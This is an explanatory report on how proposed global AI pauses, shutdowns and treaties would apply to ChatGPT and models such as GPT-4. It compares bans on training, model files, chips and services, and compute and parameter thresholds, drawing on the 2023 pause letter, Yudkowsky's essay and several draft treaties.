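# Which AI products a global shutdown would cover: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the problem of defining scope

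## ChatGPT, the models behind it, and what a ban can aim at

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers users' questions with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Since 2023, a number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI. When they explain this to the public, they tend to name a familiar product, usually ChatGPT or GPT-4, one of the models that have run inside it. The strictest version of the idea is a shutdown regime, a binding international arrangement that stops the development, and in some drafts the use, of AI above a set limit. Many of these people most fear superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks. Whether their halt would also remove ChatGPT depends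 on what exactly the rule limits.

### One product, many models

OpenAI has replaced the model inside ChatGPT many times. The service launched with GPT-3.5. OpenAI added GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*, and for a while subscribers could switch between the two. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a later member of the GPT-4 family; by then GPT-5.2 had become the most popular choice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the newest pair, one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work.

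OpenAI told users that it will generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing capacity, and it set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 Sol from the chat window. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) collected complaints, including one from a subscriber who planned to cancel over the retirement. ChatGPT itself remains available as its models change. Under the two-generations rule, it should no longer offer any model from the GPT-4 family, so a literal ban on GPT-4 would now change nothing for people who use the chat window.

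The service also runs several models at once. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from before the GPT-6.2 launch, lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Pro, Business and Enterprise customers could choose the GPT-6 Pro option, which ran on GPT-6 Astra. A model can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in August 2026, when OpenAI altered it to make it more reliable with facts (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

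OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly active ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). If each account belonged to a different person, that would be about one in seven people alive. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the company's earlier announcements, including 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and over 900 million in February 2026. All of these are OpenAI's own counts, and the paying total includes both business seats and personal subscriptions.

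About 1.1 billion weekly ChatGPT users don't pay, and presumably nearly all of them use Luna. A ban that named GPT-6 Astra, the model in the headlines, would not change the replies they get.

### What stands behind a reply

OpenAI builds a model in a training run. Thousands of chips process a body of text for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. Developers then usually train it further with examples of good answers or rewards for correct ones, which is called post-training. The result is a very large file of parameters. To answer a question, OpenAI runs a copy of this file on chips in a data centre, which is called inference. OpenAI repeats this step for every message a user sends, but trains each model more or less once.

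Both kinds of work use the same sort of chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies. During 2025 it used roughly half of its capacity for research and training and the other half for inference.

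A ban can target the training run, the model file, the chips or the service. Suppose someone on ChatGPT's free plan types a question tonight and the ban takes effect tomorrow.

If the ban covered only new training runs, ChatGPT would keep working as it does now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop large new training runs "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Its inspectors would first determine whether a given set of chips is running existing AI or training something new. Users would notice the ban only gradually, as new models stopped appearing. Drafters would also have to specify whether the ban covers corrections to existing models, like the one OpenAI made to Sol in August, which presumably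 involved some further training.

A training limit can also miss much of a laboratory's computing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, and only a smaller part for the final runs that produced finished models. A rule that limits the size of single runs does not cover small experiments unless the text also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does.

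An order against the file would require OpenAI to delete or lock away the parameters of a particular model. The company could comply and send users' questions to a different model, much as it does whenever it retires one, and users would get replies in a slightly different style. Such an order can remove a model only while the developer holds every copy. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run on suitable hardware, the company can delete its own file, but thousands of other copies will remain.

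Switching off the chips is the only measure here that is certain to stop ChatGPT from replying, at least until OpenAI finds other chips. Because OpenAI rents them, a government could send the order to the cloud companies. The shutdown would affect every model those machines serve, including small ones that no treaty drafter worries about.

Finally, a government can shut down the service. Italy did so on 31 March 2023 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data and lack of age checks, and let it return four weeks later. Such an order does not affect training or the model's parameters, and the same model may remain available under another brand. On the day GPT-4 reached ChatGPT, for example, it was also available in Microsoft's Bing.

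### Counting the operations

Several of the rules that matter here use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model makes a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 operations. The program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4.

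GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, is a good example because OpenAI published the inputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiply the two and you have about 5.2 × 10^22; six times that is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. (The calculation leaves out one component, the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%.)

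Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. A 500-token reply from a model of GPT-3's size therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP, and about 1.8 billion such replies would equal the training run's compute. ChatGPT's present users could reach that number by asking one or two questions each. Serving the public therefore soon uses more compute than training did, and a threshold based on training compute excludes all of it.

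Newer models complicate the calculation in two ways. Many have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active ones. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, needs a separate calculation. For each token the model generates during this training, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass that writes it, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model for comparison, and the usual 6 for training, for a total of 10.

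A model's training compute also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run. By that measure, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total compute for the project, including experiments, was likely higher. A newer and better chatbot can therefore rank below an older one on this measure.

### Eight test products

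This report uses eight models, from 2019 to 2026, to compare definitions. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI text generator, small by current standards. The early debate was about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are open-weight models. Grok 4 comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were flagship models in 2026.

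The flagship models are already dated. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were on the market in November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older Astra on a broad index of test scores at about a sixth of the cost per task.

| Test product | Developer, year | Parameters public? | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
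|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | yes | roughly 10^21 | a magazine's comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, 2022 | no | no firm figure | probably between GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | no | 2.1 × 10^25 | secondhand reports of chips and duration |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | yes | about 4 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | yes | about 5 × 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
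| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | no | about 5 × 10^26 | vague company statements |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, 2026 | no | no estimate | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 2026 | no | no estimate | |

The GPT-2 figure of about 10^21 FLOP is inferred from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which says that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's training a million times. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* says only that the figure is below 10^23. The MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring for new training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so a run of about 10^21, like GPT-2's, would need neither. If GPT-3.5 took more compute than GPT-3 and less than GPT-4, its training used between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which could put it on either side of the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit.

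The often-repeated figure for GPT-4's training compute is an uncertain estimate. OpenAI never disclosed the inputs, so Epoch AI used a different method, multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50%. The chip count and running time come from secondhand reporting. Epoch calls the result "low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP and, more strongly, gives GPT-4 in its documentation as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a class with a margin of 31 times in either direction. Taken literally, that margin gives a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it applies to the whole class and probably overstates the uncertainty about GPT-4. A weak cross-check comes from the start-up Inflection, which reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for one model and said that its next had used 40% of GPT-4's compute.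 If the next model took at least as much as the first, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it isn't clear how Inflection would have known GPT-4's compute.

The compute estimate for Grok 4 rests on the same kind of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at top speed. At 30 to 50% of that speed in practice, the total is between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations, a little under Epoch's compute figure and of the same order of magnitude. In September 2025 Grok 4 was the largest model to date by Epoch's estimates, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

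Nobody outside the companies appears to have published an estimate of the training compute for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because the exact figures are often proprietary, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative points out. EU rules required OpenAI to describe Astra's training data, but the official form has only three boxes for the amount of text. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the top one, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and gave no parameter count. If Astra had 100 billion active parameters, the formula would give at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and with a trillion it would give at least 6 × 10^25.

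Astra's training compute also can't be calculated from its hardware without knowing how long the run lasted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), but he gave no duration. If the run used 100,000 Blackwell-generation chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and running at 40% of top speed, ten days of training would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a hundred days about 9 × 10^26. Several US laws apply from 10^26 FLOP, which lies between the two.

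Epoch AI's remaining method is to infer compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known figures, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and the guess for one DeepSeek model was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which spend extra computing on each answer, and this excludes today's flagships. For older Claude models it had slightly more evidence, such as Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which it derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Its guess for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26. Fable 5 may well lie above that, but GPT-5 is a reason not to assume that each new flagship takes more compute than the last.

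A regulator with legal powers could demand the compute figures. The uncertainty is a problem for outsiders and for anyone who wants to tell the public in advance which chatbots a compute limit would cover.

### Where the line can run

After deciding what to stop, drafters still need to set a boundary, and the texts of 2023 to 2026 contain four kinds. A compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP. A capability threshold depends on what a system can do in tests. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework because, with the right tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A product-type rule depends on what a service is for or how people use it, so a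 provider can't avoid the rule by switching models. Finally, a text can name a model and measure others against it, as the open letter of March 2023 did when it asked laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

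## GPT-4 as the dividing line: the 2023 pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, is the best-known attempt to halt AI development using a named model as the limit. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

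The letter is dated eight days after GPT-4's release, and the institute published it on 28 March, two weeks after the release.

### Why GPT-4, and what the pause left alone

The letter doesn't explain the choice, but some reasons are fairly clear. Most people in the field thought GPT-4 was the strongest model in existence, as even a hostile essay, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, conceded. A line at that level would affect only future systems, so no company would have to withdraw anything. GPT-4 was also the institute's main evidence. Both papers the institute cited for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" were about GPT-4. And no law yet defined AI models by training compute, so the drafters had no official number to use.

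An early draft also named GPT-5 and described it as already in training. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted that draft, but OpenAI told WIRED that GPT-5 wasn't in training, and the final version doesn't mention it. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't start training GPT-5 "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. If so, a six-month pause might have had little effect on OpenAI.

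The institute addressed existing products most clearly in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days after the letter. It wrote that the pause did not imply a ban on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". ChatGPT users would have kept GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and would only have had to wait for the next, stronger model. Microsoft could have kept GPT-4 in Bing. OpenAI could also have continued improving both models, since the letter asked developers to make existing systems more accurate and safer.

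This explicit exemption appears only in the FAQ, which nobody signed, and the institute warned there that its answers might not reflect the signatories' views. Apart from the few experts the institute had consulted, signatories first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it. Still, the letter's central demand concerns training, and the letter states that AI development in general could continue, so the FAQ's reading is natural.

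### Testing "more powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, also pointed out that the letter did not define this, and added that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips used to train it.

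The institute answered this objection in its FAQ. It wrote that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though the institute didn't suggest a number.

A good argument for the proxy is that a ban on training needs a quantity that a company and an inspector can both know before the run begins. Developers have to plan the computing in advance, but they find out how well a model performs only after they have trained it.

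The threshold was hard to apply because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret. A rival planning a training run of 10^25 FLOP in April 2023 could not have been sure whether the pause would cover it. Only OpenAI could have settled this, by disclosing the figures.

The FAQ also uses a different wording, "larger than GPT-4", which would normally refer to the number of parameters. A model can be smaller than GPT-4 in this sense and still exceed a compute limit set at GPT-4's level. For example, if a company builds a model with half of GPT-4's parameters and trains it on three times as much text, the training run takes one and a half times as much compute as GPT-4's, by the formula for training compute.

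A model trained with less compute can also be the better one. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took roughly a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute and does far better than the original GPT-4 on tests of mathematics and programming. Under the letter's words, a pause would have prohibited it. Under a compute threshold at GPT-4's estimated level, DeepSeek could have trained it freely. (If GPT-4's true figure were at the very bottom of Epoch AI's margin of error, R1 would be over the limit on both readings.)

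GPT-4 with new tools would not have counted under any of these readings, because a developer can connect a finished model to a search engine or a booking site without training a new one. OpenAI announced such plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March, the day after the letter's date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought most of the new risk would come from such connections. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that bigger models were no longer the main source of new capabilities, and that developers now gained more by linking models to each other and to the outside world. Altman also said that OpenAI was building things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

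Further post-training of GPT-4 is the hardest case to classify. The institute wanted developers to make existing systems more accurate, but a more accurate GPT-4 is arguably more powerful. A compute limit doesn't resolve this either. If the limit equals the compute used to train GPT-4 and inspectors add later training to that total, a single day of fine-tuning puts GPT-4 over the limit. A workable rule would need a limit somewhat above GPT-4's total or a separate allowance for updates, and the letter and the FAQ include neither.

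Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was right, although his company, OpenAI, had withheld the figures that would have made the GPT-4 line more precise.

### How the press and the pollsters put it

Reporters had to explain all this to readers who mostly knew one AI product. The Reuters report *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023) correctly described the demand as a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other outlets named ChatGPT instead. WIRED's headline announced a call for "a Pause on ChatGPT", though the article described the demand accurately. PC Gamer's *Tech luminaries including Musk and Wozniak beg AI pioneers* described a pause on the development of advanced systems "including ChatGPT", and a headline in The Wire referred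 to a pause on "AI tools like ChatGPT".

Some journalists misreported what the letter proposed to pause. Computerworld's *Tech big wigs* described the pause on training as a pause on "upgrades" and, in the headline, on "AI rollouts". Kahn's Fortune headline referred to a "6-month ban" on creating powerful AI, though his article explained that work on existing systems could continue. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote of systems more powerful than "ChatGPT-4", and World Economic Forum (2023) coverage also used "ChatGPT 4", but no product or model ever had that name. The Reuters article that quoted Mitchell called ChatGPT the "predecessor" of GPT-4, although GPT-4 was running inside ChatGPT.

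Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have thought they would lose their chatbot, though none of these reports said so. A different group probably added to the confusion that same week by asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. *Doge Fan Elon Musk & Others Sign Letter To Halt ChatGPT Upgrades* (Bhuyan), from a cryptocurrency news site, may be the most accurate of the loose versions. The pause would have had roughly that effect, delaying ChatGPT's next big upgrade, though the institute was happy for smaller improvements to continue.

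The main opinion polls avoided product names. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. About 69% were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 American adults on 14 April, but also told them that other technology leaders disagreed. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Differences in samples and methods may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably mattered too.

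At least one survey did name GPT-4, and asked whether laboratories should stop training anything more advanced for at least six months. But that question was still about training, and nobody seems to have asked Americans that spring whether they would give up ChatGPT, so the 69% can't count as support for switching it off.

### The critics and the institute's replies

The proposed pause left existing products alone, which might reassure users but was a serious defect to researchers concerned with present harms. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, answered with a joint statement published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic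 media, but objected that it did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data or the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules that force developers to document their training data and make them responsible for what their products generate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a pause on new development does nothing about the harm that deployed models already cause. They cited the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also pointed out that attackers could already trick existing chatbots into leaking confidential details. They favored regulating each application through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant. Product-type rules like these could have changed ChatGPT in 2023 without affecting any training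 runs.

The institute replied in its FAQ that it took present harms seriously and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. This answers the accusation of indifference, but not the objection about deployed models. The pause itself would not have affected ChatGPT, although some of the letter's longer-term requests, such as liability for harm caused by AI, would have eventually.

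Other critics thought a line at GPT-4 was unfair. According to *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, it would have held OpenAI in place while competitors, some of whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. Musk's signature added to the suspicion, since his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in the drafting. The FAQ's reply to a related worry, that other countries would catch up, is that six months is too short. But the essay's complaint is partly correct, because any limit set at the leader's current level restricts the leader first and lets everyone else continue until they reach it.

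Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it, which he also opposed. The institute pointed to the scientists who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that containment could work for language models, because the know-how was widespread and costs were falling. They noted that a 4-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. But the pause was aimed at training runs that only a handful of companies could afford, for which containment was more plausible.

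A few people wanted a firmer proposal. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, shared many of his colleagues' concerns but didn't sign because he thought the letter lacked "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans", as Murray reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too short.

### What happened to the line

No pause took place. When the six months ended in September 2023, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute (2023), complained that the companies acknowledged the risks but wouldn't say when or how they might slow down. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them. By then the institute was asking for compulsory registration of large concentrations of computing power, and for a rule that developers prove powerful systems safe before getting a licence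 to deploy them. Such a rule could have affected ChatGPT more than the pause would have, because OpenAI might have had to withdraw the product if it couldn't prove it safe.

Other models soon passed GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which had higher published test scores than GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 and launched GPT-5 on 7 August. So many users were upset by the change that Altman brought back an older model, and he admitted to reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch, according to Fortune (2025).

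GPT-4 was a reasonable marker for the six-month pause the letter proposed. Reusing the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" for a permanent halt is harder, because its effect now depends on whether the ban covers training or use. In March 2023 no chatbot on the market was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so banning either the training or the use of stronger models would have left ChatGPT as it was. Today, if governments banned only new training above GPT-4's level, every current chatbot could stay online, but if they banned the use of anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI would have to remove almost everything ChatGPT now offers, very probably including the default model on the free plan.

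Comparison with GPT-4 has also become harder because outsiders can no longer test it in ChatGPT. A regulator would need OpenAI to keep the old model and make it available. The regulator would also have to decide which GPT-4 it meant, because OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name. A limit in FLOP would not depend on one company's archive, but it would also become outdated because developers learn to get more out of the same amount of compute, as DeepSeek did with R1. Drafters who want a lasting limit at "GPT-4 level" would have to specify what they are measuring and who may lower the number later.

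## The call to shut everything down and the treaties drafted from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the pause letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it. On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published his proposal, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He argued that, under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people. He estimated that learning to make such an AI safe could easily take thirty years, so he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but wouldn't save anybody.

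Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would also shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the compute anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as developers learned to train with less. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, he wanted the members to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added that he meant the risk of the other country retaliating, and that he wasn't proposing a nuclear first strike.

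Yudkowsky did not list any products to switch off. He mentioned GPT-4 mainly to warn about its successor. He wrote that nobody understands these models well enough to know whether they are self-aware, and that if GPT-5 were as big a step as GPT-4 had been, people could no longer say it was "probably not" self-aware. His moratorium and his ceiling on computing power both apply to training, which OpenAI had already finished for GPT-4. Whether ChatGPT would be shut down therefore depends on what he meant by closing the computing clusters.

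### ChatGPT without large clusters

Yudkowsky described the clusters as "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined", which suggests he was thinking of training. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on the same kind of hardware, so if governments closed every large cluster regardless of its use, ChatGPT would stop working that day.

Closing only the clusters used for training would allow ChatGPT to continue, but inspectors would have to check that the remaining machines weren't training anything. A country outside the agreement would face a serious problem, because a new data centre for answering chatbot questions looks much like one for training, and under Yudkowsky's plan a wrong guess could lead to an airstrike.

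Yudkowsky also didn't specify how big a "large" cluster is. OpenAI needs far fewer connected chips to run a model than to train it. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites leaked information that about 128 Nvidia A100 chips, an older type, run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed. Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips with very fast connections. Governments could in principle split the big clusters into separate groups of a few hundred chips, and OpenAI could run one copy of GPT-4 on each. This would probably make ChatGPT slower and more expensive, and newer models may need larger groups, but the service would continue. However, someone could reconnect the chips, which may be why he wanted to switch the clusters off.

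On the broad reading, GPT-4 would remain legal, but OpenAI would lose most of the machines that run it. The later MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by explicitly preserving access to current AI applications.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on internet text and would have to stop before they started talking or planning. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the agreement. GPT-4 fails all of these conditions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would probably meet them, but it may not need an exception. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training compute at a 100,000th of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below every compute limit in the treaty drafts of the time.

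### The limit of 500 million parameters

A few months later an Australian group, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), tried to get a treaty written from the essay. It offered prizes of 4,000, 1,000 and 500 Australian dollars to students of law, philosophy and related subjects for a draft of at most ten pages. It asked entrants to provide for the closure of large clusters and a general moratorium on large-scale research into AI capabilities. It also wanted countries to make the development of human-level AI a crime, and to ban quantum computers from any AI work. The treaty would stay in force until there was universal agreement that such research was safe and ethical.

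The brief also set a size limit, which Yudkowsky had not done. The treaty was to prohibit training machine-learning models, "or combinations of models", with more than 500 million parameters. One reader commented that this is smaller than GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, three times the limit. GPT-3 has about 350 times the limit. Nearly every model that people would recognise as a chatbot exceeds it, as do many translation and speech-recognition models that no one has predicted would cause human extinction.

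The ban also covers "combinations of models", so a phone app that turns speech into text with one model of 300 million parameters and translates it with another of the same size might count as a single system of 600 million. The organisers presumably wanted to stop developers from splitting a large model into smaller, legal ones, but they didn't explain how closely two models must work together to count as one.

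The limit applies to training, so GPT-4 and every other model that already existed could stay in use. Oddly, a company could keep selling access to GPT-4 but couldn't train a new speech recogniser with 600 million parameters. OpenAI also couldn't correct GPT-4 through further training, because fine-tuning normally leaves a model's parameter count unchanged, and GPT-4's is far above the limit. The brief also called for the closure of large clusters, which raises the same question as Yudkowsky's essay, since OpenAI could lawfully use GPT-4 but might have nowhere to run it.

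The group also called for surveillance of certain computer chips and cuts in their manufacture, in a sponsored notice for law students, Above the Law's *Advancing AI Safety* (2023). The cuts would affect even a chatbot that the treaty allowed, since its operator has to replace chips as they wear out.

The competition attracted 43 entries, according to the Campaign for AI Safety. First prize went to Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee, second to Ketan Aggarwal and third to Kanishk Kumar Singh. A draft posted on Scribd goes further than the brief by also banning deployment and use. It is unclear who wrote it or whether it won a prize. It defines "large-scale" AI, roughly, as AI on a scale beyond the reach of non-commercial developers. GPT-4 would certainly qualify, so ChatGPT would have to close. But as chips become cheaper, hobbyists and universities can afford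 larger models, so the limit would rise over time, whereas Yudkowsky wanted it to fall.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

A parameter limit doesn't restrict how much text a model is trained on. The brief would allow a model with exactly 500 million parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × (5 × 10^8) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^22, FLOP. It would ban a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, which requires 9 × 10^19 FLOP, over 300 times less. The smaller model would very likely be better, because it was trained on a thousand times as much text.

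Mixture-of-experts models also make the parameter count ambiguous, because inspectors could count all the parameters or only the active ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B exceeds 500 million either way, but under a limit in the tens of billions, its legality would depend on which count they used.

Developers can also shrink a model while keeping most of its abilities. In distillation, they train a small model on the output of a large one to give similar answers. Under a parameter limit, only the small model's parameters count, even if the large one cost a thousand times more to train.

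Parameter count has one advantage over compute, in that an inspector can check it without knowing the model's history. At two bytes per parameter, a model at the limit is a file of about one gigabyte. Someone who finds a larger file on a server can count the parameters in it, but can't tell from the file how long the training took. This would be useful for policing open-weight models, which circulate as files. The advantage still seems too small to recommend a measure that bans GPT-2 and permits a much more capable small model.

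### A compute cap that covers use

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), published in November 2023, is a complete draft treaty based on training compute. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Anyone who develops or uses a system above the draft's Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments. The treaty imposes a ban above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

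The treaty's operative article is much stricter than Miotti's abstract, which describes a ban on development that would leave ChatGPT alone. The article would require each country to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 21 times the limit, so OpenAI would have to remove it from ChatGPT and delete the model file. If the estimate is too high by the full margin Epoch allows for speculative figures, GPT-4 would fall just under the limit but still need safeguards and audits.

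Banning possession is unusually strict for software. The ban would cover a company's archived copy of an old model, and anyone who had downloaded a large open-weight model would have to erase it. GPT-3, which was trained with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, could stay in use under supervision, so the public might still have chatbots based on that 2020 model or on newer ones trained within the same limit.

Miotti's draft treaty has no exemption or transition period for models already on the market. It would enter into force 60 days after the second country ratified it. If the United States were one of the first two, OpenAI would have about two months to comply. If the United States stayed out, OpenAI could keep running GPT-4 there, but member countries would have to stop their residents from using it.

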